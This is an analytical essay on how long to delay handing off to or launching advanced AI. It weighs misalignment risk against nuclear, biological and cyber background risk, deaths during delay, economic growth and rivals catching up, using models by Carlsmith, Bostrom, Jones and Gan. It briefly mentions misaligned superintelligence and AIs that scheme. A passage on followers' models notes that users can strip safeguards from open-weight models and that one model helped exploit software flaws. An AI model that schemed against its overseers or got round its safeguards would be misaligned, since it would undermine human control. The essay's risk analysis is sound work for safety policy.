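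There are signs that the world is becoming more dangerous. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned that nuclear-armed states were taking weapons out of storage and putting them on delivery systems, and that it expects the long decline in the number of warheads to reverse, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports a United Nations survey of 1,300 people in government, business and civil society, in which 36% expected a large-scale war within a year. The survey is better evidence of alarm than of the likelihood of war, and a large war need not be nuclear.

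*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. COVID-19 killed many times that number without threatening to end civilisation, so the 0.3% figure is again far above s.

Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1% a year, which is about 10% over a century without AI. He calculates that if safe superintelligence would remove all of this risk, continuing a delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks that would be quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades. The threshold in Binder's model is slightly lower because background risk makes no difference if the handoff would have failed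 anyway.

Carlsmith's 0.1% is towards the high end of these estimates. Using the superforecasters' figure for extinction would bring the threshold below 0.01 points a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from Ord's figures, estimating that a year's delay to superintelligence would lower AI risk by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural existential risk. Including nuclear war and climate change doesn't alter the result. But this comparison leaves out engineered pandemics, which Ord considers over thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

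### How existing AI changes the risk

A pause on more capable AI would leave people with the AI they already have. If criminals, terrorists or careless governments can do more harm with it each year, the background risk s will rise during the delay. If s is 0.1% for the first ten years and 0.5% after that, the best wait in the earlier example falls from 30 years to about 14.

Biological weapons are the main worry. In the July 2025 survey, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* says that most of the experts had doctorates and 59% were expert in both biosecurity and laboratory work.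 According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, leading models now outperform human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test in the experts' own fields.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by modelling attacks by a single person. If AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker caused an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

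Scoring well on a written test doesn't show that a model can help a beginner to grow a virus, though. The company Active Site tested this more directly in a randomised trial, which Hong and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants, all novices, worked in a real laboratory. Those with help from AI models of mid-2025 did not do significantly better at completing a core set of tasks than those without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. Laboratory skill is one obstacle among several, and the forecasters also predicted that an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found that AI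 made novices five times as successful.

The trial is reassuring about the models it tested, but newer ones are considerably more capable, and skilled people may gain more from AI than novices do. The trial also suggests that forecasts based on written tests were too high at the time. Superforecasters predicted its results better than experts in biosecurity or virology did, which is a small reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimates of biological risk.

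People can also use AI to carry out cyberattacks. A cyberattack can do a lot of damage without coming close to ending civilisation, so it would matter much more to s if it disabled essential infrastructure for a long time or led to a war. Bunn asks whether answering a devastating cyberattack with conventional strikes would make escalation more likely. A government might also mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war.

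AI could make that kind of mistake more likely. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation, overwhelm leaders with information and reinforce their blind spots during a crisis. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that the Lancet Commission on 21st-century global threats to health put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top of its list of 17 threats. The commission includes bioweapons under malicious use, so some of the background risk in the coming years will come through AI.

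Existing AI systems might also be dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an AI company faces a step risk whenever it builds a stronger model and a state risk from the model it already runs. Pausing stops the step risk but not the state risk. The main example uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk and assumes that development takes 18 months at full speed. Pausing at the start greatly reduces the total risk, but pausing after about month 16 increases it if safety research continues at its usual share of computing power, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to be made safer.

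This suggests pausing before the current systems become dangerous, and Carlsmith notes that rising biological risk also favors pausing earlier. But Gan assumes that the danger ends once development is complete, which makes a late pause look worse than it would if the finished system remained dangerous. The conclusion also depends on how useful early safety research is. If stronger models make that research much more productive and early findings go out of date, it can be better to develop somewhat further before pausing.

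People could also reduce background risk during a delay. Carlsmith thinks AI tools short of superintelligence might help, and a pause could leave developers free to build them. Some measures don't need AI. Respondents to the nuclear survey thought the most promising way to reduce the risk was a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, warn against assuming that stopping technological progress is safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further progress can reduce the total risk by producing protective technology sooner and by making societies richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. This is a stronger objection to halting technology in general than to halting only the most capable AI. A pause that let companies keep developing vaccines, air filters and tests for new pathogens would preserve much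 of the benefit, though progress on these would be slower without the strongest AI.

Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a delay of several years is that the paused world might have much higher background risk. He still expects the easiest improvements in alignment to outweigh the added danger, at least at first. The earlier example supports him, because with handoff risk at 20% and falling by a tenth a year, background risk would have to reach 2.5% a year, 25 times his figure, before immediate handoff was the better choice. Even the forecasts for AI-assisted epidemics are below that, and they concern disasters far smaller than the end of civilisation. A delay of decades is harder to defend, because by then handoff risk may be falling slowly, and nobody knows what weapons people will have.

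### Whether a successful handoff would end the risk

So far the calculation has assumed that a successful handoff makes the world safe at once. But success here means only that the AIs are trustworthy and do good safety research. A company with such AIs would still have no power to disarm nuclear states or inspect laboratories. Governments would have to use the AIs' help, and some might refuse it or use their own AIs to build better weapons.

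A lag between handoff and safety lowers the overall chance of survival, but it doesn't necessarily change the best time to hand off. If the AIs always need ten years to make the world safe, delaying the handoff by a year delays safety by a year, just as it would with no lag.

The answer does change if a successful handoff only partly reduces background risk. Suppose it would halve that risk, from 0.1% a year to 0.05%, until some later date when other measures would end it anyway. A year's delay would then add about 0.05 percentage points of risk instead of 0.1. In the earlier example, people should wait about 37 years rather than 30, until handoff risk is about 0.5%. If the handoff left background risk unchanged, other catastrophes would give them no reason to hurry.

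Background risk could even rise after a successful handoff. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which advanced AI speeds up economic growth without reducing existential risk. In one version, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds a constant amount to the risk each year. AIs that followed instructions perfectly might produce this result if people told them to maximise growth. Carlsmith, too, would not be surprised if significant dangers of other kinds remained in the years after people created safe superintelligence.

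A later disaster could also undo a successful handoff. A war might leave survivors but destroy the data centres and kill most of the people who understood how to align AI. The survivors' descendants might then have to develop AI and face the handoff risk again. If there were a 10% chance of such a setback after a successful handoff, and the second attempt were as dangerous as the first, an initial handoff risk of 20% would become a total risk of 21.6%.

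Ord defines "existential security" as a condition in which humanity has escaped its current risks and has institutions that keep them low. Trustworthy AIs could make this much easier to reach, but someone still has to build the institutions. A handoff also brings security closer only if governments are willing to use what the AIs offer. Someone who wants to hand off early because of pandemics or nuclear war should therefore be able to explain how the AIs would prevent them, and how soon.

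## Deaths and benefits forgone during a delay

A sufficiently capable and trustworthy AI might be able to cure fatal diseases and even reverse ageing. Someone who dies just before that becomes possible may lose centuries of life. The ordinary deaths that occur during a delay therefore count against it, unless we care only about whether civilisation survives.

How much these deaths count against a delay depends partly on whose interests matter. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so human extinction is bad because of what it does to them. On an impersonal view, extinction is also bad because it prevents future lives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) takes the person-affecting view. It is about when to launch superintelligence rather than when to hand off, but the trade-off is much the same if a successful handoff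 soon leads to superintelligence that people can trust.

### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left to live, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such 20-year-olds die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

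If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold is lower if superintelligence does less for health. If it only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with a permanent ban, which few people who want a delay are asking for. If people can launch later at lower risk, an immediate launch could be a terrible choice even at a risk far below 97%.

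### Choosing a date

Bostrom therefore lets people choose when to launch. Before the launch, they die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. The risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year. If it falls by 10% a year, the continuous rate r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

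E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years if the launch is t years away. The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. Put another way, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This is almost the same as the rule for background risk, s/(r + s), with the individual death rate in place of the yearly chance that civilisation ends. Individuals die far more often than civilisations do, so a person-affecting view allows much less waiting.

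If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 18.6%. If it starts at 20%, that takes about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the wait is about nine years and raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910, even though a fifth of the people alive at the start would die before the launch.

The eight-month figure is less precise than it looks, because waiting eight months adds less than one year to the life expectancy of 1,120 years from launching at once. Waiting ten years gives 1,023 years, about 9% below the best result, but cuts the risk of extinction from almost 19% to 7%. Someone who cared even moderately about anything besides their own lifespan might easily prefer the longer wait.

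The best wait also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. These figures follow from Bostrom's formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
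| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for the people who die during it, and if progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that waiting longer gains little. A person-affecting view can therefore favour launching at a 50% risk of killing everyone if safety research is nearly stuck. But if the risk were 99% and would never fall, people should never launch, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years is worth less than the 40 years they have left.

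### How many people would die while waiting

The death rate in the model is too high for a short delay. Bostrom chose 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or about 60 million of more than 8 billion people. Much of the population is young, and most of their deaths are decades away. By assuming a constant rate, Bostrom counts many of those deaths during a possible delay.

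This changes the result a lot. Suppose the death rate among people alive today starts at 0.75% and rises to about 0.9% over ten years as they age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is then nearly ten years rather than eight months, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 7%.

A rougher calculation leads to the same conclusion. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. If the first year of delay lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, it prevents about 160 million expected deaths, compared with the roughly 60 million deaths that a year's delay means. So even someone who cares only about existing people has a good reason to wait at first, if safety research makes that much progress.

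### Discounting, quality of life and attitudes to risk

People may not value all years of life equally. Bostrom adds several refinements one at a time, keeping the 2.5% death rate. Applied to a risk that falls by 10% a year, his formulas give these results:

| What people value | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
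| Future years less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after a launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with moderate aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, while the danger of dying in the launch is near. But if life would be much better after a launch, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life would be ten times as good, a 3% discount rate raises the highest risk at which people should launch from 19% to 32%.

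The better life would be after the launch, the less time people should wait, but only up to a point, because they have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, they should never launch at a risk above about 34%, even for an infinitely good life, because waiting would improve their chance of getting it.

Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that would double their remaining years if they won. Bostrom represents this risk aversion by raising the discounted, quality-adjusted years in a life to the power of 0.74, a typical value from studies of how people value health. Doubling those years makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable. This lengthens the wait, though not dramatically.

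The best date also differs from person to person. In the basic model, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone who expects to live sixty more should wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the older person would wait about four months and the younger one almost 13 years. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than comfortable people.

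Many philosophers and economists think policy should give extra weight to the worst-off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick are badly off and have little time left. One might reply that old people have already had their share of life and that dying young is worse. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, years beyond about seventy add little, which would favour a much later launch. He rejects this view because old age is unattractive mainly due to illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

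These patients' answers show that very old people value living longer, but not that they would risk everyone else's life for it, which is the choice at issue here. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

### Does the result depend on radical life extension?

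Bostrom wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had picked the 1,400-year lifespan "somewhat arbitrarily". The exact figure has little effect on the optimal wait once it is large. Raising it to a million years shortens the wait from eight months to five when the initial risk is 20%, and leaves it at about nine years when the risk is 50%. This contradicts one reader's suspicion that a lifespan that long would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

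A much smaller gain would lengthen the wait. Starting from 20%, the wait would be two and a half years if a successful launch gave people an average of 200 more years, and almost eleven if it gave them 60. The case for haste therefore depends on superintelligence extending lives by a large factor and on most people receiving the treatment.

Another reader questioned whether most people would get the life-extending technology. Companies might charge too much for it, governments might keep it from rival countries, or elites might keep it for themselves. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. An immediate launch would then give people a longer life expectancy than a permanent ban only if its risk of killing everyone were below about 0.001%.

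Bostrom also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone, but the outcome could be better or worse than that. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, in which case even a very high chance of misalignment could be tolerable. Some readers worried about futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. The model gives a failed launch a value of zero, so it can't represent a future that people would rather die than live through.

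### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds it striking that Bostrom leaves out future people entirely, given that his earlier work helped found the movement for taking the far future seriously. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility, because readers will take the paper as a case for speed, and Bostrom can respond to any objection by saying he was only exploring one moral view.

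Replying to similar complaints on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a better, more complex view, or deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has influence in proportion to its plausibility. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one element at a time. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that nobody can take a recommended launch date directly from his results.

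A second objection is that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A doctor deciding on surgery would ask what the patient wanted, but Kulveit thought the paper gave the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. He accepted that a wish for humanity to continue would need separate treatment, and suggested that AI could help people understand the world better.

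Another critic imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, though on a narrow person-affecting view little would be lost. The same critic said that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have gambled humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave future generations in debt. But governments can spend less on future people without being indifferent to whether there are any.

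Matthew Barnett, the critic of appeals to irreversibility, defended the paper's focus on existing people. He argued that if potential future people count equally, they are so numerous that the billions alive today count for almost nothing, and he considers any moral view with that result unacceptable. He also thinks a government that delayed a cure by regulation would be harming patients, much like a gunman who stopped a surgeon from operating. An opponent in the discussion replied that failing to speed up a cure is different from causing a disease, and that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. That distinction matters for blame but doesn't change the number of deaths. Barnett acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

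A third objection concerns consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. If he is right, launching superintelligence on the date that maximised life expectancy would override the wishes of the people it was meant to help. But a young, healthy majority might choose to wait at the expense of a dying minority, which would be unfair even if decided by a vote.

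One reader pointed out that, for life expectancy, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, though it is arguably the better of the two because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting a technology develop. His answer seems correct, but it implies that life expectancy alone can't settle when to launch.

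### Why the impersonal view favours waiting

Bostrom had dealt with the impersonal view much earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent argument for speed. The local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling them. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be far greater. To a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, nothing may therefore seem more important than faster technology.

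But extinction would mean losing all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses a tiny fraction of what people could achieve. If the resources last a billion years and people would use them evenly, one year of delay wastes a billionth of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total in expectation, which is as much as 10 million years of delay would waste.

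The two views disagree about delay because value disappears much faster on one than on the other. In Bostrom's model of existing people, a year's delay destroys about 2.5% of the value of a successful launch, because that proportion of the beneficiaries die. On the impersonal view, it destroys about 0.0000001%, because other people will be born to take their place and most of the stars will still be shining. If the risk of launching starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, an impersonal planner who faced no other dangers would wait about 160 years, until the risk was around one in 100 million. Nuclear war and pandemics would make such a long wait unwise, but on this view the benefits people forgo in the meantime hardly matter.

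The argument doesn't require utilitarianism, but it assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value can be added together and that later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Someone who thinks there is no reason to create happy people, or who discounts future lives heavily, can reject it.

People who give some weight to both views need a way of combining them. If they add up lives, the impersonal view dominates because it counts so many more of them. In a moral parliament, each view would have a limited number of votes, so both would keep some influence. A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model with a simpler compromise, in which existing people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year, this lengthened the wait from eight months to eleven years. Existing people would still expect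 to live for more than 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%. Giving up half of their life expectancy would extend the wait to at least 28 years in every case the reader examined.

Giving fairly small weight to future people therefore leads to much the same answer as using realistic death rates for existing people. Both support a delay of about ten years if the risk starts at 20%, safety research keeps reducing it by a tenth each year and no competitor launches first.

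### How much risk is economic growth worth?

AI could also make people richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk this would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, and brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. He says these figures are made up to illustrate the trade-off.

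The answer depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they consume. Estimates from the United States put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. One more year of AI growth therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so people should continue. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

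How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's welfare, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
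|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with γ at 2 they should accept only a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from another year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%, so people should stop at once in all three cases. Jones concludes that the decision is very sensitive to numbers nobody knows.

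When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption gives only finite welfare. With γ at 2, Jones's formula puts the average American's welfare today at 6, on a scale where infinite consumption would give 7. A one-off chance of infinite consumption would therefore justify a risk of at most one in seven. Poorer people start lower on the scale, so they have more to gain and should accept larger risks than rich people.

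Longer life is the exception. Jones points out that a lower death rate is the same kind of benefit as a lower risk of extinction, so it doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. People who would refuse a 5% risk of extinction for great wealth might accept a much larger risk for a doubled lifespan. This explains why Bostrom's figures for acceptable risk are so high, and why they fall so far without radical life extension.

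Jones's simple model also leaves out alternatives to AI growth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would make people 55 times richer in about 200 years. In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), Tom Houlden extends the model to include growth without advanced AI and pauses for safety work, and finds that the possibility of other growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. People who wait give up the chance to become rich sooner, but they can still use AI later if it becomes safer. Later prosperity does not compensate those who die before then.

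### What existing AI could still provide

Restraint on more capable AI needn't stop people from using the AI they already have. If existing systems can help researchers find drugs and help companies become more productive, people forgo only the additional benefits that stronger systems would have brought during the delay.

One of Bostrom's critics on LessWrong called the choice between superintelligence and today's medicine a false one. Narrower AI tools might bring large benefits without the same danger, and some might help people make wiser decisions about the next step. Another critic noted that Bostrom modelled many possible rates of safety progress in detail but never estimated how likely a medical breakthrough would be without superintelligence.

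Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay launch by 50 years, until the technology was much safer. Those 50 years would expose people to no more risk of death than ten years do now. Even if existing AI only halved the death rate in his basic model, the best wait would grow from eight months to six and a half years at an initial risk of 20%, and from nine years to fifteen at an initial risk of 50%.

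He doubts that such gains will come quickly. New treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide, and most deaths are from age-related and other medical causes. In his replies to readers, he said progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and gave this as another reason to pause as late as possible, when the available AI would be most useful.

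Restraint also involves a trade-off, because companies need computing power both to serve customers and to do safety research. Gan estimates what customers would lose if an AI company first devoted all its computing power to safety and then resumed development. By then the company would have more computing power, so it could develop AI as fast as originally planned and still have some left over for safety. In the main scenario, if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The risk of catastrophe during development is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1%.

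Gan's figures cover the services that AI companies sell, but not the value of the lives that a cure for ageing might save. They suggest that the commercial loss from a moderate delay could be small compared with the reduction in risk. Nearly all the loss would fall at the beginning, when the company was serving no customers. A pause that stopped only the development of stronger models would avoid this loss, and services could expand if companies gave the freed computing power to customers. But then there would be no extra safety research, and the delay might achieve little.

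The medical loss is harder to estimate because nobody knows which cures require superintelligence. It also depends on how long treatments take to reach patients after they are discovered. If trials and manufacturing would take ten years after a successful launch, governments could cut that to nine by expanding trial capacity and building factories during the pause. Patients would then get the treatments no later, even if the launch came a year late.

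## Less careful developers catching up

Even if only one company could build advanced AI, the danger of nuclear war and the deaths of people who might have been cured would be reasons not to wait too long. Several companies can build it, so a developer that waits also risks being overtaken by a less careful rival, which could lead to a worse handoff than the one the developer postponed.

A developer that is clearly ahead can pause without risking being overtaken, as long as the pause is sure to be shorter than its lead. If its rivals keep working at the same pace, each month of pausing shortens that lead by a month. Being overtaken makes a catastrophe more likely only if the rival would handle the handoff worse.

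Suppose handing off now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another month of safety work would cut this to 19%. There is a 10% chance that a rival will hand off first during that month. If the rival's handoff would also carry a 20% risk, waiting lowers the total risk to 19.1%. If the rival's risk is 30%, waiting raises the total slightly, to 20.1%, and if it is 60%, the total is 23.1%. In general, if q is the chance of being overtaken during the extra month, waiting reduces the risk only if

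(1 − q) × (fall in the leader's risk) > q × (rival's risk − leader's risk now).

A leader can therefore protect itself by making its rivals safer. Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research suggest publishing and promoting alignment methods, so that other companies' AIs are less likely to be misaligned.

Besides the risk of catastrophe, Carlsmith worries that restraint could lead democracies to lose their lead to authoritarian governments, which might use AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. The trade-off would exist even if the authoritarian country's AI were just as safe.

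### How large the leads are

The leading American companies' models get similar ratings from users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which means that voters would prefer its model about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. But these votes measure how much people like the answers, which is a poor guide to who will automate AI research first.

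Other researchers measure the gap between the United States and China in months, by asking how long ago the leading country had a model as good as the other's latest. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skill in cyberattacks and cyber defence in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index.

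| Source | Models | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

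The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. On 26 October 2026 the South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth in the world on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model. Six weeks later the same model was twelfth and 18 points behind, according to the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. In those six weeks, American companies released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, real software engineering tasks and more questions that developers can't see in advance.

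CAISI found a similar difference between public and private tests. On a well-known public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably more reliable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Moonshot's July model performed significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

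A company deciding how long to pause should allow for this uncertainty. If it believes it has eight months and really has four, it could lose its lead halfway through its safety work. The estimates also compare released models, and either side might have stronger ones it hasn't released.

There is less evidence about how much riskier the followers would be. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to exploit software flaws. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. These results suggest that some followers take less care to prevent misuse. They don't show whether those companies would be worse at detecting scheming or more willing to hand off to an AI they didn't understand.

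### What chip controls do to a lead

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for years. Chinese companies got around this partly by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences intended to limit such access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress half as fast, and an American lead over it would last about twice as long during a pause.

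American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to The Business Times, better safeguards against distillation are part of the reason Z.ai missed its November target for a new flagship model. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the US government and American companies clamping down at the same time on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

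Distillation can also make a lead last longer, because a follower that learns from the leader's models will slow down if the leader stops releasing better ones. A company six months ahead might then be able to pause for more than six months before anyone overtook it. But other leading companies would have to stop too, or the follower could copy from them.

Chip controls may become less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. 祁 attributes much of China's earlier progress to better algorithms and more efficient training, which let Chinese companies come close to American models with far less computing power. In late November Z.ai released a model with 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. This is the company's own claim, but it shows the kind of work that a chip shortage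 encourages.

Export controls on China also don't limit competition between American companies. If Anthropic paused alone, it would have to worry first about OpenAI and Google, whose latest models are only three points behind its own on the Artificial Analysis index.

A country can use a longer lead to work on safety, race further ahead, or bargain. Carlsmith describes a 2024 proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a coalition of democracies to block rivals' access to chips, gain a clear advantage, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they support its strategy. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Carlsmith warns that the more a country relies on pressure, the greater the risk of conflict. A rival that expects to lose might also take more risks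 with safety to keep up.

### How long a paused leader would stay ahead

Carlsmith calculates how soon a rival with fewer chips could catch up with a leader that had stopped. He uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppose the rival has a fraction f of the leader's computing power and starts with equally good algorithms. Then

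time to catch up = log₂(1/f) × halving time.

A rival with 10% of the computing power needs about 3.3 halvings, which takes about 27 months. One with 1% needs about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months.

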